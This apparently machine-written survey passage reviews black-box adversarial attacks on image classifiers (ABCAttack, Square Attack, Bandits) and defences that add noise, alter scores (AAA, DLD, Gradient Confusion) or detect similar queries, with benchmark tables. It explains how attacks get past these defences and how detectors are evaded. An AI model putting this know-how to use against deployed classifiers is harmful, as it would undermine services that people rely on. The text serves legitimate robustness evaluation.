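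The next table shows selected results from RobustBench as of April 2026, for an L-infinity bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any attack recorded on the leaderboard has produced.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, method of Madry's group (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
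| CIFAR-10, best WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, best overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best overall | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Under attack, even the best defended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. It is also much larger than the undefended network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic training images. The 98 robust models on this list date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

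*VanillaBench* warns that comparing robust models with the most accurate ordinary ones confuses the effect of training with that of architecture. When both models use WideResNet-28-10, the robust one in the table is 2.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, though it had 20 million synthetic images to learn from. The gap can be far larger on ImageNet, where *BlackboxBench* lists a clean accuracy of 76.13% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 54.53% for one trained against perturbations of 8/255.

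Against these networks, *BlackboxBench* found that query attacks succeeded less often but needed about as many queries when they succeeded. The success rate of MCG, which relies on substitute models, fell by only 10% to 15% under any of the defences tested. But one of the two adversarially trained networks in that comparison was trained for a bound of just 1/255, while the attacks used 0.03, nearly eight times as much. Adversarial training guarantees little protection outside the norm and bound used in training, as the 2.4% on Madry's network shows.

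### ABCAttack on defended classifiers

Cao and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on six defences, most of which make gradients unreliable. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the closest match an image generator can produce. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's internal values for each query. The JPEG and bit-depth defence compresses the picture and reduces its number of colour levels. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input lies relative to its neighbours. A k-winners network keeps only the largest values in each layer, and the ensemble defence combines several networks trained to differ.

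| Defence | Dataset | Bound | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.031 | 20,000 | 62.4% | 1,066 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 64.6% | 986 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 20,000 | 67.4% | 1,491 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 88.4% | 701 |
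| JPEG and bit depth | ImageNet | 0.05 | 30,000 | 78.0% | 4,893 |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 362 |
| k-winners, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 70.4% | 937 |
| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 89.5% | 893 |
| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 96.3% | 448 |
| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 98.3% | 744 |

The paper contradicts itself about the ensemble. For a bound of 0.031 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the success rate is 89.5% in the table but 71.4% in the text, and nothing else in the paper settles which is right. The text also gives the bound for the 98.3% result as 0.031, but the table's 0.05 is almost certainly correct. Going from the 96.3% result for 0.05, with an average of 448 queries, to 98.3%, with an average of 744, implies about 15,000 queries for each additional success, as one would expect from images that needed between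 10,000 and 20,000. Starting from either of the figures for 0.031 gives impossible results.

The Defense-GAN row is also doubtful. Its bound is 0.03, a tenth of what Cao's team used elsewhere on MNIST, and they report adding an L2 term to the score for this test. They compare their 62.4% with 45% for BPDA, a white-box attack that replaces a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but the comparison means little because the bounds don't match.

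The high success rate against LID also needs careful interpretation, because researchers proposed LID to detect adversarial examples. Cao and colleagues report how often the classifier was wrong, but not how many of the altered pictures a detector would have flagged.

ABCAttack has a 70.4% success rate against the k-winners network, so it fails on nearly 30% of the correctly classified images. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a specific defence, had already reduced an adversarially trained k-winners network to 0.16% accuracy. The ABCAttack paper quotes that figure in a sentence that could suggest ABCAttack achieved it. RobustBench lists a different k-winners network at 18.50% accuracy under standard AutoAttack and 7.40% after one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack, so restarting the query attack evidently helps against networks like these.

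ABCAttack still finds many adversarial examples against several of these defences. Its results are less useful for measuring how much protection the defences add, because Cao's team report no undefended baseline for the rows with a bound of 0.031. At 0.05, the JPEG defence lowers the success rate on ImageNet from 90% to 78%, if both tests used the same network and input size. The team acknowledge that the specialised white-box attacks succeed more often than ABCAttack, especially on adversarially trained models.

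### Noise and altered scores

Other defences target the query process. The simplest adds fresh random noise to each picture before classifying it. Suppose the noise shifts each reported margin with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new candidate truly lowers the margin by 0.003. The difference between two reported margins then has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the comparison comes out wrong 42% of the time. If the true improvement is 0.03, it comes out wrong only 2% of the time. A search that stores its best score can also keep rejecting better pictures because an earlier one scored well by luck.

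Noise disrupts gradient estimation more, because the method divides the difference between two scores by the probing step. With a step of 0.001, an error of 0.014 in the difference becomes an error of 14 in the slope. Consistent with this, Javeri and colleagues found that input noise on CIFAR-10 cut the success rate of Bandits from 98.0% to 41.5%, but that of Square Attack only from 99.4% to 80.5%.

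An attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same picture repeatedly. In the example above, submitting each candidate ten times would reduce the share of wrong comparisons from 42% to 25%, but would take ten times as many queries. This may be why *BlackboxBench*, which allowed 100,000 queries in its tests of defences, found that noise mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed. With a budget of 1,000, more attacks run out of queries before they succeed, so the success rate falls.

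AAA, short for Adversarial Attack on Attackers, leaves the picture alone and changes the scores. Its linear version divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one:

reported margin = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

Here L is the true margin and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2. Within an interval, every comparison is reversed and every gradient estimate points in the opposite direction. An attacker who notices this can move the other way, so a second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent it.

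The *Dashed Line Defense* (DLD), from February 2026, breaks each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two formulas. If b is the lower end of the interval, the reported margin is one of

upper = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower = b + hτ − h(L − b)

The paper sets τ = 6 and h = 0.3, with bands 0.12 wide. The table follows a picture as its true margin steadily improves.

| True margin | Reported by AAA-linear | Reported by DLD |
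|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 2.95 | 0.89 |
| 2.95 | 3.05 | 3.87 |
| 2.80 | 3.20 | 0.96 |
| 2.60 | 3.40 | 1.02 |
| 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.55 |

The attack ranks two candidates correctly when both are on the upper formula and backwards when both are on the lower one, and a candidate on the upper formula always looks worse than one on the lower. An attack that has reached 0.89 will reject every later picture in the table. It can make further progress only with a single change large enough to take the true margin below zero, which would already be a success. A gradient estimate made inside one band is either 0.7 or −0.3 times the true slope. If the probing step crosses into the next band, the jump between the formulas outweighs the slope.

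### How these defences performed

*Dashed Line Defense* compares the three approaches on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, using Square Attack with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. It also tests three adaptive versions of the attack. One switches between seeking lower and higher margins whenever progress stalls. The other two sometimes accept a worse picture, one with a fixed probability and the other with a probability that falls over time (simulated annealing). The table shows the remaining accuracy of a WideResNet-50.

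| Attack | No defence | Noise, 0.01 | Noise, 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Fixed probability | 36.4% | 52.8% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

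Switching direction removes most of AAA-linear's protection and much of AAA-sine's. DLD's lowest results on three networks are 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%, each the best in the group.

But the attack behind that 60.9%, simulated annealing, is weak. It leaves 58.1% accuracy even without a defence, so its result against DLD is mostly due to the attack's weakness. DLD's lowest figures, which the paper describes as worst cases, are the lowest among only four tactics. None of the four involves averaging repeated answers, the obvious response to noise, or trying to recover the true margin from the altered scores.

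A theorem in the same paper limits the success of an ordinary search against a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. If one step can change the margin by less than ε (not the perturbation bound here), the chance of success is at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, where p is the chance of using the upper formula. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, this is about 0.05%. In the experiment, standard Square Attack succeeded on about 30% of the pictures protected by the randomised version. The theorem requires small steps and a starting margin of at least τ, and Square Attack's large early squares probably break the first condition.

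The defences harm honest users in different ways. Noise changed the label of 2.6% to 4.2% of the pictures that the WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. Javeri and colleagues found a smaller net loss of accuracy, 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 1 point on CIFAR-10 at the lower noise level, partly because noise also corrects some mistakes. DLD never changes the label, but it can badly distort the confidence score. With two classes, a true margin of 5.9 means 99.7% confidence, but DLD would report about 51%. A hospital or moderation team that refers uncertain pictures to a person would then refer many needlessly.

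Success rates against noise also depend on how the evaluator counts successes. With noise of 0.01, Square Attack fooled 83.5% of ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-50 in 1,000 queries in one of the two papers, and 53.6% on a WideResNet-50 in 2,500 queries in the other. The papers used different networks, but they may also have defined success differently. Noise can change a borderline picture's label from one query to the next, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label looks stronger than one whose final picture must be misclassified again in a second test. An evaluator should resubmit each final picture several times and report how often it is misclassified.

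### Gradient Confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to mislead attackers by altering the probabilities that the network reports. For each query, it computes the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel, then looks for probabilities that would make the gradient of the reported margin point as far as possible from the true one. The top label stays the same, and the total change in the probabilities is meant to stay within 0.5.

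If θ is the angle between the true and reported gradients, the chance that a random-search comparison comes out wrong is at least

θ/180° − a correction that grows with the step size.

An angle of 50° would make about 28% of comparisons wrong for very small steps. The correction grows with the number of pixel values, so the guarantee may be meaningless for steps of a realistic size. A gradient estimate converges to the wrong direction, and averaging can't fix this because GCD is deterministic.

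The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query.

| Defence | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Input noise | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 25.1% | 21.1% | 47.3% |
| AAA-sine | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% |
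| GCD | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% |

GCD is the best defence against two of the three attacks. On the transformer ViT-B/16, however, Square Attack succeeded more often against GCD (33.8% of images) than against AAA-sine (26.7%).

When Square Attack succeeds against GCD on CIFAR-10, it takes an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Nearly all the successes must therefore come from the starting stripes and the first few squares, and further searching adds almost none. Restarting with new stripes would be a natural next test.

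The published explanation doesn't account for the defence stopping the attack so completely. Along Square Attack's path on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the two gradients differed by only 25° to 28° on average. Following a gradient 28° off still lowers the true margin 88% as fast as following the right one. AAA also more than halved Square Attack's success rate, although its average angle was only 8° to 10°. Perhaps the altered scores jump between neighbouring pictures, which would disrupt comparisons without affecting the measured angle.

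GCD adds about 15% to the time needed to classify a picture. It also distorts the scores more than competing defences do. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. That is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the program rescales the probabilities after enforcing the limit.

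Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive versions of Square Attack against GCD on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers and succeeded on 24.0% of pictures. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.1%. Both rates are below the 33.8% that ordinary Square Attack achieved under an L-infinity bound on the same network, though the adaptive tests may have used a different norm. Neither method targets GCD's particular weakness, and averaging is pointless against a deterministic defence because it wastes nine queries out of ten.

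A more basic limitation of AAA, DLD and GCD is that they keep the top label, so they have no effect on an attacker who ignores the scores, as *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledges. The label-only DPAttack, which fools an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every picture, would do just as well against one with any of these three defences. Their accuracy under Square Attack is therefore a poor estimate of the classifier's robustness, and an evaluator should include a label-only attack whenever a defence alters the scores. Defences that add noise do disturb labels, but in the targeted tests by *BlackboxBench*, the label-only attack RayS still succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence tried.

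### Detecting similar queries

A service can also detect an attack from its queries. Most query attacks submit long runs of nearly identical pictures, which few honest users do. A detector stores a compact record of each customer's recent queries, compares every new picture with them, and raises an alarm when too many are alike. The service can then refuse further queries or suspend the account. Until then, the attack's comparisons and gradient estimates work normally, so the detector limits the number of queries without making the classifier more robust.

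The operator has to store and search records of past queries. Honest customers can also trigger false alarms, because frames from a security camera or a burst of photographs of the same object may look much like an attack. A stricter threshold catches attacks sooner but interrupts more of these customers. Adaptive attackers have defeated published detectors.

An evaluator should test the classifier with the detector switched off, then report separately how many queries an attack makes before the first alarm and how often ordinary traffic triggers one. The query count matters a great deal for ABCAttack, which submits ten noisy copies of the same picture before its search begins, but less for an attack that often succeeds with its first few pictures, such as MCG against a ResNet-50.
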